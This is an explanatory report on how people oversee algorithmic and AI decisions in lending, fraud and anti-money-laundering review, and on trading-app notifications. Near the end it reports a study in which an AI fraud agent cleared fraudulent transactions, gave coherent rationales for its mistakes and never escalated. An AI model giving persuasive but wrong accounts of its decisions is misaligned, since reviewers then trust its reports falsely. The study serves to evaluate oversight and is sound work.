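*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized comparison of algorithmic and human underwriting in car lending. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones, which weakens the case for the common plan of automating easy cases and giving people the hard ones. But the people worked without the algorithm's advice, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with it.

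The models in all these studies are out of date, so how often people beat them is weak evidence of how often people would beat a lender's current model. The value of the same human judgment also depends on how accurate the model is. In the invented example, the analysts who saw the small number followed 90% of correct advice and rejected 70% of wrong advice, which raised accuracy from the model's 80% to 86%. If a new model is right 95% of the time and they respond in the same way, they will reject 9.5 pieces of correct advice in every 100 cases and fix only 3.5 mistakes, because there are far fewer mistakes to find. Accuracy will be 89%, six points lower than if they had left the model alone.

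### Overseeing fair and unfair advice

A bank may also want people to catch a model that discriminates. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do, with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in banking and half in human resources. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and the interviews that followed.

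The 705 banking professionals each chose between two loan applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300. They could return any amount. The professionals earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had returned, so they had a reason to pick trustworthy people.

Some participants decided without a model. Others saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, or from a "fair" one that did not. The researchers told each group with a model which kind it had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

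The professionals gave little weight to either model. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, according to the conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Despite the warning, they were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

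The generic model biased the professionals' decisions even though they often disagreed with it. Without advice, they somewhat favored women. With the fair model, that preference disappeared. With the generic model, which favored men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. Advice can have this effect even if it changes only a few decisions, as long as it always favors the same groups. A bank whose staff agreed with a model barely more than half the time might wrongly assume that they were correcting its biases.

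The professionals' own preferences for one gender or nationality influenced their choices as much with a model as without one. In interviews, 13 participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for feedback on results and guidance on when to override a recommendation. In the experiment they had neither of these and no real applicant to question, and they were paid only a few euros on average. A loan officer who could lose her job over a discrimination complaint might pay closer attention to the warning.

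### Deciding before seeing the score

One remedy is to have the analyst record her own decision first, then show her the score and let her revise it. That way she can't use a reassuring score as a reason to skip the evidence. The bank also learns what she would have decided alone, so it can tell whether seeing the score made her decision better or worse.

In the best-known test, members of the public chose healthier ingredients for meals. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs that made people think before accepting advice, such as having them decide first, reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A bank using such designs could expect complaints from its analysts too, and would lose some of the time the score saves. An analyst who decides first may also stick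 to a wrong answer when the score is correct, replacing over-reliance with under-reliance.

A milder approach is to encourage staff to question the model. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. But the European professionals already disagreed with their models a great deal, and it cost them money. Encouraging disagreement can help only people who can tell which recommendations are wrong, so it should work best where staff have information the model lacks and accept its recommendations too readily.

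### Withholding the score

The two fraud experiments had conflicting results on whether hiding the score makes decisions more accurate, but decisions were slower in both when it was hidden. Even without seeing the score, analysts can tell roughly where it fell. A fraud analyst knows that a payment reached her because its score was in the middle range, and a money-laundering analyst knows that an account scored high enough to raise an alert.

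Withholding the score from a small random share of cases is more useful, because it gives the bank a permanent comparison group. If a bank reviewed 10,000 payments a month and hid the score on 500, the extra 28 seconds per payment would add about four hours of work a month. Once the outcomes were known, the bank could check whether the score was still helping. For money laundering, where outcomes often stay unknown, it could compare only the decisions, not their accuracy.

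### What explanations are good for

There is little evidence that explanations of the kind tested on the fraud analysts reduce over-reliance. They slowed the analysts down and did not improve their decisions. In interviews after the 2022 experiment, one analyst said that explanations that didn't make sense were easy to ignore, while another checked each one against the data, which took longer. Fluent written rationales may be no safer, since Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, found that an AI agent gave coherent rationales for its mistakes.

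The analysts wanted to see how accurate an explanation had been on earlier payments and how it compared with their team's past decisions. They also wanted the relevant data on one screen so they didn't have to scroll. The experiments didn't test any of these ideas. Putting the data on one screen might save time even if the analysts ignored the explanation.

Even if explanations don't help an analyst decide faster or better, they can be useful to other people. A developer who sees that a model relies on an absurd feature can fix the model, and a lender may need to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

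### Planted cases with known answers

A bank could use unmarked old cases to measure over-reliance directly, as well as to study alert fatigue, if the model was wrong in some of them and the file contains enough evidence to show it. The bank then counts how often analysts follow the correct scores and how often they follow the incorrect ones. It should tell staff that it runs such tests, because discovering secret tests would damage their trust.

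A bank learns very little about one analyst from a few test cases. If she follows 12 of 20 wrong scores, her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If she follows 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Reviewing 100 card payments at 51 seconds each would take her an hour and a half, but 100 money-laundering alerts at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours. For those alerts, a bank would do better to spread the test cases over the whole team and measure the effect of the display or the training instead of each individual's performance.

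Planting too many wrong scores would also change what the bank is trying to measure, because analysts would come to think the model is less reliable than it is and begin to reject good advice. The test cases should therefore be a small part of the queue, and most of them should carry correct scores.

### Sending each case to the model or to a particular analyst

If people improve some decisions and harm others, the bank can try to predict which cases they should handle. In a method called learning to defer, software estimates the expected cost of mistakes by the model and by each available analyst on a given case, then assigns the case to whichever has the lowest, within each analyst's capacity. An analyst who is good at spotting stolen cards might get payments that may involve one, while the model decides cases where it tends to do better than she does.

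The workload limits mean that not every case can go to the person who is best at it. Suppose Ana would be wrong about 10% of stolen-card cases and 4% of false-identity cases, and Ben about 30% and 6%. Each has time for one case, and there is one of each kind. If Ana takes the false identity, where she is most accurate, and Ben takes the stolen card, the expected number of mistakes is 0.34 (0.04 + 0.30). If they swap, it falls to 0.16 (0.10 + 0.06), because Ana's advantage over Ben is much larger on stolen cards.

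Researchers have few real teams on which to test such methods. FiFAR, a public fraud dataset released in 2023, supplies the decisions of 50 simulated analysts on synthetic applications for bank accounts. The analysts have different error rates and biases, and their workloads are limited. Researchers can therefore compare assignment rules on identical cases, which a bank could never do with live customers. But the simulated analysts follow formulas, so they don't resent being sent only the hardest cases, lose their skill on the cases the model has taken over, or change their minds because they see a score.

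A real bank would also struggle to estimate what each analyst is good at. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an analyst who is wrong 10% of the time and one who is wrong 15% of the time, it would need about 700 cases with known outcomes from each. It would need that many again for every kind of fraud it wanted to compare, and some of the estimates would be out of date by the time it had them. Deng avoids this by leaving a payment with the analysts as a group unless recent random audits support automating it. This loses the benefit of matching cases to individual analysts, but it needs much less data, and a team of three analysts could realistically use it.

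## Retail investors and trading-app notifications

Unlike fraud analysts, retail investors have no duty to review an alert and no colleague to check their response. The broker that sent the alert may also profit if they trade. An investor who ignores an alert that a share has risen 5% usually loses nothing, so the greater danger is that investors will act on an alert without good reason.

A price alert is rarely false in the way a money-laundering alert can be, because the share price did move. But the move matters only if it should change the investor's plans, and it almost never should for someone saving for a retirement thirty years away.

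### Four kinds of message

Trading apps send at least four kinds of message, and the broker's interest differs between them. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of message | Example | What the broker stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Price-move alert | "A share you own is down 5% today" | It may earn money if the customer trades |
| Margin or loss warning | "Add money or we will close your position" | It avoids an unpaid debt, and may keep the customer trading |
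| Risk warning on a product | "Most customers lose money on this product" | It may lose a sale |
| Promotional message | "See what everyone is buying" | It may earn money if the customer trades |

Margin warnings matter to people who trade with leverage, which means holding a position larger than the money they put up. An investor who puts up £1,000 to hold £5,000 of shares has leverage of five to one. If the shares fall by 10%, the investor loses £500, half the stake, and the broker may demand more money or close the position.

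### Simulated trading apps

*Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment for the FCA that tested notifications on 9,140 people in the UK, about half of whom used trading apps. Each participant received 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in real money, to divide among six companies' shares and three funds. For the next five minutes they could trade, or earn a penny for each short code they transcribed correctly. Prices moved unpredictably around the same average growth rate, and each trade after the first allocation cost 2% of its value. The best strategy was therefore to invest everything at the start, then transcribe codes rather than trade.

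One group used a plain version of the app. Another saw a new notification every 15 seconds, even while transcribing. Messages such as "Is it time to buy or sell? Company F had recent gains!" combined a price alert with a promotional nudge. Three other groups saw flashing prices, a leaderboard of successful traders, or points that improved their chances in a £10 prize draw.

People with the plain app made 13.6 trades on average. Notifications added 1.5 trades, or 11%, and points added 1.6. Notifications also raised the proportion of trades in high-risk shares from 36% to about 39.5%, but did not make people's portfolios significantly riskier. The app sent notifications only about medium- and high-risk shares, never about the low-risk funds, and this selection may have steered people toward risk.

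Notifications increased trading more among women than among men, and led participants aged 18 to 34 to end with riskier portfolios. People with low financial literacy reacted more than others to flashing prices and the leaderboard, but the researchers report no such difference for notifications. Some of these differences could be due to chance because the study compared so many features and groups.

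The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian regulator, has tested related features. In its first experiment, participants traded $10,000 of experimental money over seven simulated weeks. Those who earned points for trading made 39% more trades than the control group, according to Insurance Portal's *Regulator draws attention to gamification techniques used to influence retail investors*, although the points were worth at most a few cents. A list of the most-traded stocks did not increase trading overall, but it made people 14% more likely to trade the stocks on it. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that points had a smaller effect in their experiment because they charged participants for each trade.

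In the OSC's second experiment, participants traded promoted stocks 12% more often when the stocks appeared on a social feed, according to Lexpert's *Ontario Securities Commission report examines impact of gamification on investor behaviour*. Neither OSC result measures the effect of notifications, but both suggest that an app can change what people trade without giving them any information about a company's value.

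### A broker's messages and leverage

Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking*, studied people trading their own money, using the records of a UK-licensed broker that sells contracts for difference (CFDs). A CFD pays the change in a share's price without the customer owning the share. Customers could choose leverage of up to ten on each trade. In February 2017 the broker began sending short messages, such as "$HRI shares up over 5.0%", when a share had moved more than 3% in a day or 15% over several days. It also sent reminders of companies' earnings dates. All of this information was already public.

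The broker sent each message to only a small fraction of the 243,617 customers in the sample, on average a little over 2,000 for a large daily move. The researchers could therefore compare recipients with other customers who traded the same share on the same day. Comparing trades before and after a message would not show its effect, because the price move itself might make people bolder.

For each group, they measured the change in leverage between a customer's last trade in the week before the message and the first trade in that share in the 24 hours after it. Suppose the recipients' average leverage rises from 5.0 to 5.4 and the other customers' from 4.8 to 5.0. Both groups had the same news, so the estimated effect of the message is the difference between the two increases, 0.2.

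In a 2022 study in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Arnold and colleagues estimated that the message raised leverage by 0.19, which on a £1,000 stake means holding £190 more in shares. The increase is modest for customers who could choose a leverage of ten, but the message contained no new information about the company.

The main weakness is that the broker did not choose the recipients at random. It was more likely to message people who had recently looked up the share, and they may have been about to take more risk anyway. The researchers repeated the analysis without those people. They also compared recipients' risk-taking after a message with the same people's risk-taking after similar price moves in the same shares, before the broker started sending messages. The effect remained in both tests, so the broker's choice of recipients probably doesn't explain it, though only random selection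 would rule that out completely.

Customers clicked on 8.2% of the messages and traded the share within a day after 1.39% of them. Half of these trades came within about 80 minutes. The broker sent more than 20 million messages in 13 months, so customers traded after more than a quarter of a million of them, though some would have traded anyway.

Men increased their leverage by about 0.20, while women's increase of 0.07 was too small to distinguish from zero. Customers under 35 reacted more than those over 54, and inexperienced customers slightly more than experienced ones. Younger people also took more risk in the FCA's experiment, which matters because 47% of UK trading-app users are aged 18 to 34, according to The Paypers' *FCA publishes findings from its trading apps review*. The FCA's experiment found that women made more trades, while the broker's records measure how much customers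 borrowed for each trade, so the two results for women don't necessarily conflict. Customers who choose CFDs are also an unusual group.

### Robinhood's 5% alert

The US broker Robinhood sends an alert to customers who own or follow a share when its price moves 5% from the previous day's close. Customers receive these alerts unless they turn them off, so there is no large group of owners without alerts to serve as a comparison. *How Do Brokerages' Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing* (Moss, 2022) therefore compares the moments just before and just after a share crosses the 5% threshold. When a share's gain for the day rises from 4.8% to 5.1%, the news about the company is much the same as it was a minute earlier, but Robinhood's customers have just received an alert.

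Moss compared trading in the 15 minutes before and after a share crossed the 5% line, in about 279,000 cases between 2017 and 2020. He had no access to customers' accounts, so he identified small investors' trades in US market data by their prices, which often include fractions of a cent. Small investors were already trading more before the alert, presumably in reaction to the price move. Other traders, mostly institutions, were too, but had no reason to react to a Robinhood alert. He scaled their trading pattern to match small investors' increase before the alert, then subtracted it from small investors' trading. The jump that remained is his estimate of the alert's effect.

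After a share rose 5%, small investors made about eight more trades than the 29 they had made in the previous 15 minutes, an increase of 27%. Moss estimates that 1% of the Robinhood customers who owned the share traded it within an hour. His method would fail if a 5% rise attracted small investors for a reason other than the alert, such as 5% being a round number, so he repeated the analysis during Robinhood outages and at 4%, where Robinhood sends no alert. Both checks supported his explanation.

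After a price rise, 75% of the customers' additional trades were sales, and after a fall, 83% were purchases. Glaze's *Fast-Thinking Attention and the Disposition Effect* found that Robinhood's notifications strengthened investors' habit of selling shares that have gone up and keeping those that have gone down. In an experiment by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, which Gathergood and colleagues describe, notifications reported three consecutive price moves in the same direction. Some participants sold after rises and bought after falls, even though the prices were random and past prices contained no information.

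### Do the extra trades lose money?

The evidence that notifications cause trades is much stronger than the evidence that they cause losses. In the FCA's experiment, each additional trade lowered a participant's return by about 0.1 percentage points, so the 1.5 extra trades should have lowered returns by about 0.15 points. But chance variation in returns was much larger, with a standard deviation of almost 29 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the researchers would have needed about 570,000 people in each group instead of about 1,800. Their finding of no significant difference in returns is therefore weak evidence that notifications are harmless.

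Arnold and colleagues found no detectable effect on the return from each trade. But if an investor's trades lose money on average, making more of them with more leverage increases the total loss. Moss found that small investors' buying and selling predicted the next week's prices about as well after an alert as before it. This suggests that the additional trades were no worse informed than usual, but it doesn't show that they were worth making.

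In *Playing the market*, the FCA also compared real investors' results across several apps. Returns were significantly worse on apps that used more features of this kind, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA reviews trading apps* (2025). But people who enjoy frequent, risky trading may choose apps with more notifications and prizes, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap the features caused.

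### A 5% or a 10% threshold

The percentage a broker chooses strongly affects how many alerts its customers receive. Suppose an investor owns twenty volatile shares, and the daily price change of each has a standard deviation of 3%. Over a month of 21 trading days, there are 420 daily price changes that could each trigger an alert. The table gives the expected number of alerts if price changes follow a bell curve. It also gives the expected number if they have the same standard deviation but include more extreme moves, as real share prices do (modelled with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

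| Assumed price changes | Alerts a month at 3% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 133 | 40 | 0.4 |
| More extreme moves | 76 | 27 | 4 |

Under the more realistic assumption, raising the threshold from 5% to 10% removes about five in six messages. A broker that planned with a bell curve would expect the 10% alerts to almost disappear. The true numbers would be higher in every column, because the table includes only moves that last until the close, while an app also sends alerts for moves that reverse during the day. The alerts would also arrive in clusters, since shares tend to fall together.

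Removing five in six messages would probably prevent fewer than five-sixths of the trades they prompt. Arnold and colleagues found that leverage increased most after messages reporting the largest price moves, and a 10% threshold keeps those messages.

A single percentage also doesn't account for differences in volatility between shares. A threshold of three standard deviations of a share's daily movement would be 9% for the shares in the example, but 3% for one with a standard deviation of 1%. Customers could also set the threshold themselves, as Fidelity, Vanguard and some other brokers allow. Someone who asks for an alert when a share falls to $40 has probably thought about what to do then, which is less likely when the broker turned the alert on.

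### Warnings meant to protect

None of these studies tested a margin warning, a loss warning or the effect of repeating a product's risk warning. Fixed percentages and calendar dates triggered the alerts in the field studies, and a timer triggered the notifications in the FCA's experiment, so the results also don't show how investors would respond to a warning based on a machine-learning risk score. Brokers may have tested such warnings on their own customers without publishing the results.

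Arnold and colleagues cite trials from other fields in which simple text messages helped patients take their medicine on time and students stay in college. But those patients and students mostly wanted to do these things. An investor who acts on a margin warning has to accept a loss or risk more money, and many people will put that off.

The closest evidence in finance is a laboratory study by Elliott and colleagues, described by Moss, in which investors estimated a company's value more accurately when they received only information relevant to that value. *Ontario Securities Commission Publishes Research On Using Gamification To Improve Investor Outcomes* announced a later OSC experiment with over 4,000 Canadians on game-like features that could help investors and on ways to reduce the harm from other such features.

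The effect of messages may fade with repetition. *Paying Attention*, an earlier draft by Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2019), reported an "attention satiation effect". In the later version, the effect on leverage was larger when the researchers counted only each customer's first message. This fits the idea that people get used to messages, though the two estimates come from different sets of trades. For price alerts, such fading would protect investors. But customers tired of price alerts might turn off all notifications and then miss a margin warning, so brokers should let customers turn off price alerts and margin warnings separately.

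A broker could test an early margin warning by sending it to a random half of its leveraged customers, while everyone still received the broker's usual warnings. It should compare the customers' total losses, not just how many of them responded, because adding money keeps a position open. If the price keeps falling, a customer who added money will lose more than one who ignored the warning. To measure whether customers respond less as warnings accumulate, the broker could also vary how many they receive before the one that matters.

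### Helpful information or a push to trade?

When Robinhood introduced its alerts in 2016, it argued that customers who weren't always watching the market might otherwise miss an opportunity or important news. An alert can save an investor from checking prices all day. But customers who opened the app on a given day in 2021 did so seven times on average, so alerts don't seem to have stopped them from checking, though they might have checked even more without them.

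Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned in 2021 that brokers often tune features such as notifications to increase revenue or the time customers spend on the app. Machine learning could make this worse. Arnold and colleagues found a larger increase in leverage among young men and among customers who had lost money on the same share. A model trained to maximize trading might learn to send more messages to these customers, even if nobody at the broker intended to target them.

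In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on predictive analytics that would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in the technology they use to influence investors. Disclosing the conflicts to customers would not have been enough. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and would have to propose a new rule to revive the idea.

US brokers must still act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but this duty covers a notification only if it counts as a recommendation. The association of North American state and provincial securities regulators proposed that it should count if a broker used "any means, method or mechanism to feature or promote" the investment. In a letter to the association, Robinhood (2023) objected that this wording could cover nearly anything a customer sees, including educational pages and newspaper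 advertisements. The objection is reasonable, but a narrower rule could distinguish a notification that only gives a price from one that prompts the customer to consider whether it is time to buy.

The UK relies on a general rule, the Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 to products on sale. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers, to avoid features that exploit their behavioral biases, and to test their products. In 2025 the FCA reviewed 12 trading-app firms. The firms recognized the need to use features such as push notifications and prize draws responsibly but lacked checks on whether customers understood them, according to *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws* (Sikder, 2025).

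In October 2025, the OSC published the results of its examination of online brokers (OSC, 2025). According to Mondaq's *OSC report on digital engagement practices*, staff found some useful messages, such as account security alerts, but also promotional or unsubstantiated language in push notifications.

In *Gamification Revisited*, the OSC also encouraged brokers to experiment on their own platforms. A large broker could turn off price alerts by default for a random tenth of its new customers, then compare their trading, leverage and returns with those of the other new customers after a year or two. With hundreds of thousands of customers, the broker might detect the small differences in returns that the FCA's experiment could not.

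## Software that closes alerts without an analyst

A broker can turn off alerts that don't help its customers, but a bank has to deal with every alert from its transaction monitoring. Sharma cites an industry estimate that anti-financial-crime teams spend about 27% of their hours on false alerts. Banks have begun to give part of that work to software, which can rank the alerts in the queue, draft a recommendation for an analyst, or close alerts itself.

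| What the software does | What the analyst sees | What she may never see |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the queue | The alerts themselves, highest score first | Alerts so far down that she runs out of time |
| Drafts a recommendation | The alert, a summary of the evidence and a suggested decision | Evidence that the software left out of the summary |
| Closes alerts | Only the alerts that the software passes on | Every closed alert, unless someone samples them |

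In practice, software that only ranks alerts or drafts decisions for approval can have the same effect as software that closes alerts itself. If analysts reach only the top 60% of a ranked queue, the ranking has in effect closed the rest. The software is also making the decisions if analysts approve each draft after a glance.

### HSBC's risk scores

In 2023 Google Cloud launched a product that replaces alerts from fixed rules with a machine-learned risk score for each customer. HSBC was already using it, and investigators still examined the customers with high scores. The companies said that HSBC found two to four times as much suspicious activity as before, with 60% fewer alerts.

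If both figures come from the same comparison, a bank that used to get 1,000 alerts, 50 of them true, would now get 400, with 100 to 200 of them true. Its precision would rise from 5% to between 25% and 50%. But both figures are claims by companies, one of which sells the product, and they don't measure how much crime the software scored too low for anyone to investigate.

### Drafts that an analyst must approve

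FIS, a US supplier of banking software, sells an agent that gathers the evidence on an alert, compares it with what is normal for that customer and recommends a decision. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) reports that no case can close until an analyst confirms the recommendation. Each statement in the agent's draft links to the record that supports it, and the system logs the recommendation and the analyst's decision.

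Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the agent, projects that the agent will cut the time for a first review by more than 90% and for a full investigation by about 98%. FIS cites research showing that analysts spend 40% to 60% of an investigation assembling data. If that is right, software that did all the assembling would save at most 60% of the time, and the rest of the projected saving would have to come from the time analysts spend weighing the evidence and writing up conclusions.

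Bank of America's staffing estimate implied about 5.6 hours per investigation, and a 98% cut would leave less than seven minutes. In that time, an analyst could read a summary and open a few links, but she would have little time to look for anything the agent had missed. Amalgamated's figures are projections, so its analysts may take longer.

### Community Federal Savings Bank

Community Federal Savings Bank, a small bank in Queens, New York, let software close alerts without an analyst. In May 2026 the OCC (2026) announced an order against the bank for failings in its anti-money-laundering program. The bank had about $866 million in assets, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*, but it provided US dollar accounts for the money-transfer company Wise and issued Crypto.com's prepaid card.

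The OCC found that the bank's payments business had grown quickly since 2020 and that its controls had not kept up. The bank had not adequately adjusted its alert filters and thresholds to the risks of that business. An automated triage system then "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", and faults in its "logic, data, and methodology" led it to close some that it should have passed on. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

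The system failed by closing alerts that deserved a review. A high closure rate does not prove a fault, because if 95% of a bank's alerts were false, a perfect triage system would close 95% of them. The order doesn't specify what percentage of alerts the system closed, how many it closed wrongly, or whether it used machine learning or fixed rules.

The OCC also found that the bank did not understand what some of its payments customers did or why they moved money. The order does not link this to the triage system, but bad customer records could easily lead such a system to close alerts it shouldn't. Suppose a bank's file describes a customer as a payroll company when it forwards money for traders abroad. Large, regular wires look normal for a payroll company, so the software closes the alert, and it will close the next one for the same reason. When a triage system closes every alert on a customer,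 nobody may ever have looked at that customer, whereas at Bank of America the software reused an analyst's earlier clearance, so a person had looked at least once.

The bank's internal auditor missed the program's weaknesses and did not effectively test its high-risk areas. The bank might have exposed the triage faults by taking 200 old alerts that had led to suspicious activity reports, running them through the system and counting how many it closed. If it had closed 40, the bank would have known that something was badly wrong, even without knowing the cause. The test should leave out any alerts that developers used to build the system, since the system may do unusually well on those.

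The order requires an outside consultant to look for suspicious activity that the bank failed to report. American Banker says this review will include transactions behind the automatically closed alerts, although the order leaves the scope to be set in a plan that the OCC must accept. The order imposes no fine or limit on growth. The bank said it had begun improving its compliance well before the order, but the OCC had warned it in a 2020 agreement that required it to plan how to control its money-laundering risk.

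### Starling's 17 seconds

The UK bank Starling has an AI agent that investigates an alert from transaction monitoring, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers. Starling built the agent into its core banking system, so the agent can read account histories and live transaction data without waiting for other systems to supply them.

Starling has not disclosed how much people review the agent's decisions. If nobody confirms them, the software is closing alerts by itself, but if an analyst confirms each one, the agent resembles the FIS one and 17 seconds is the time it takes to produce a draft. Starling also hasn't disclosed the number of alerts, the share that are false, how long investigations took before the agent was introduced, or whether the agent runs on Starling's own language model or another company's.

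The agent's speed makes it harder to keep reviewing every decision. It could decide about 5,000 alerts a day if it worked through them one at a time, around the clock. An analyst who spent six hours a day checking decisions, at five minutes each, would get through 72, so the bank would need about 70 analysts to check them all. Starling may have far fewer alerts than that, but a bank with a large volume would probably have to check only a sample.

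In 2024 the FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 for failings in its sanctions screening and for opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. The bank had grown from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and its controls had fallen behind. According to The Paypers, managers had no information on the volume of sanctions alerts, and the bank had no formal method for testing its screening. These failings involved a different system, so they are weak evidence about the new agent. Starling may well collect such figures for the agent without publishing them, but outsiders need them to judge it.

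### A coherent reason for a wrong decision

An agent's written audit trail helps a reviewer only if good reasons and good decisions usually go together. Sharma tested an agent on PaySim, a synthetic set of about 6.4 million mobile-money transactions. A machine-learning classifier scored the transactions, and the agent investigated 60 with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of which were fraudulent.

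The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model released in 2024. It could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the main features behind it, the links between the accounts, and the most similar known cases of fraud and of honest activity. It then had to choose "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and write down its reasons.

The agent was right on 39 of the 60 cases (65%). Treating every transaction that the classifier scored at 0.5 or higher as fraud would have been right on 43 (72%). The agent overruled the classifier eight times, each time clearing a transaction scored as fraud because it was closer to a known honest case than to a known fraud. Six of the eight were fraudulent. One of those six was a withdrawal of about 411,567 with a score of 0.677, which the agent cleared even though it called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" in its rationale.

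Sharma concludes that the coherent rationales led to misplaced confidence. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure anyone's confidence, because no analyst read the rationales as part of it. The sample was also very small. If each override had been equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still occur about 29% of the time. A newer model might also do better than the one tested.

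Testing the agent on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases may make it look worse than it would in use. Its overrides wrongly cleared six frauds and correctly cleared two honest transactions. In PaySim's test data, only about 0.18% of transactions with middling scores were fraudulent. If the agent behaved the same way on 10,000 of those, it would wrongly clear about four frauds that the classifier had caught and correctly clear about 665 honest transactions. A bank might accept that trade-off, depending on the sums at stake. These estimates are very rough because they are based on only eight overrides, but they show why a bank should test an agent on its real mix of cases.

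The agent never chose to escalate. After seeing the results, Sharma tried a rule that would send a case to a person if the agent disagreed with the classifier and the score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. Of the other 58 decisions, 19 were wrong, and in 15 of those the agent had agreed with a mistaken classifier. No rule based on disagreement can find that kind of error, so a bank that uses such a rule also needs to check cases where the two agree.

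### Evidence before automation

Deng asks how much audited evidence a fraud team needs before it lets software decide. The team picks a group of low-scoring payments and sets a limit, for example 2%, on the share that may be fraudulent. It audits a random sample, waits for the outcomes and calculates the highest fraud rate reasonably consistent with those outcomes. Because the audits are out of date by then, it adds an allowance for how much fraud may have risen since. If the total is within the limit, the software may approve the group; otherwise, the payments stay with the analysts.

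In the best case, where the audits find no fraud, the team needs 149 audits to support a 2% limit at 95% confidence, assuming the fraud rate hasn't changed since. If the rate may have risen by one percentage point, the team needs 299 audits, and if by 1.5 points, 598. If it may have risen by two points, no number of old audits is enough. The method in the paper is stricter because it repeatedly tests dozens of possible thresholds, and each test adds a chance of error.

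On one day in the simulation, for example, the team had 6,643 audits of online payments, on average 15 days old, and 85 of the payments were fraudulent. The calculated upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just inside the 2% limit, so the software approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. The evidence did not support automatic blocking, so people decided the other 490. They also audited 308 of the approved payments. Of all the approved payments, 41, or 1.48%, turned out to be fraudulent.

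The margin that day was 0.094 percentage points, which over 15 days allowed for fraud to rise by only about 0.006 points a day. To allow for a faster rise, the team would have had to automate a smaller group or none.

Deng ran the method on three sets of past transactions and drew the audits at random ten times for each set. The results assume that fraud has not changed since the audits.

| | Online payments | European card payments | Blockchain transactions |
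|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions tested | 334,125 | 140,021 | 13,123 |
| Share audited | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Limit on fraud among approved | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Average share automated | 84% | 67% | 81% |
| Range across audit draws | 81–88% | 33–96% | 65–87% |
| Actual fraud among approved | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |

For the card payments, the share that the software could handle depended heavily on which transactions the team happened to audit and on how fast the team assumed fraud could change. If the team assumed that fraud in online payments could rise by 0.01 points a day, the automated share fell from 84% to 71%. At 0.05 points a day it fell to 5%, and at 0.1 points to zero.

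Nobody knows the right allowance in advance, and the past data were too sparse for Deng to estimate a useful one. In a separate simulation where automation was unsafe, a team that made no allowance for a real rise in fraud wrongly authorized automation up to 99.96% of the time. With the correct allowance, it did so at most about 4% of the time. An allowance 50% too large almost eliminated wrong authorizations but also prevented nearly all safe ones.

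A simpler policy that set the thresholds once, from earlier audits, also kept overall fraud within the limits in all three datasets. It automated more of the card payments and blockchain transactions but slightly fewer of the online payments. In these tests, fresh audits therefore mainly provided assurance, which would matter most if fraud changed suddenly.

A bank could use the same approach before letting software close money-laundering alerts, counting an error whenever the software would close an alert that deserved a report. The evidence would be harder to get. If outcomes took 90 days to arrive and risk could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the allowance for that rise alone would use up 0.9 percentage points of a 2% limit. Often there would be no confirmed outcome, and the bank would have to rely on a second analyst's judgment.

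### Checking the closed alerts

A bank that lets software close alerts needs to keep checking the closed alerts, because it can't find the wrongly closed ones in the records of alerts the software passes on (the selective-labels problem). If the software closes 10,000 alerts in a month and 50 of them (0.5%) deserved a report, a random check of 200 closed alerts finds one error on average, but about 37% of the time it finds none (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

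| Closed alerts checked at random | Errors expected | Chance of finding none | Errors that a clean result can't rule out, at 95% confidence | Hours, at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 37% | up to about 150 | 100 |
| 600 | 3 | 5% | up to about 50 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 5 | under 1% | up to about 30 | 500 |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes every error. If the reviewer recognizes 80% of errors, the chance that a check of 200 finds none rises to about 45%.

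A risk-weighted sample finds more errors for the same number of checks. Suppose the 1,000 closed alerts with the highest risk scores contain 30 of the 50 errors. If the bank checks 150 of those and 50 of the other 9,000, it can expect to find between four and five errors, and the chance of finding none drops to about 1%.

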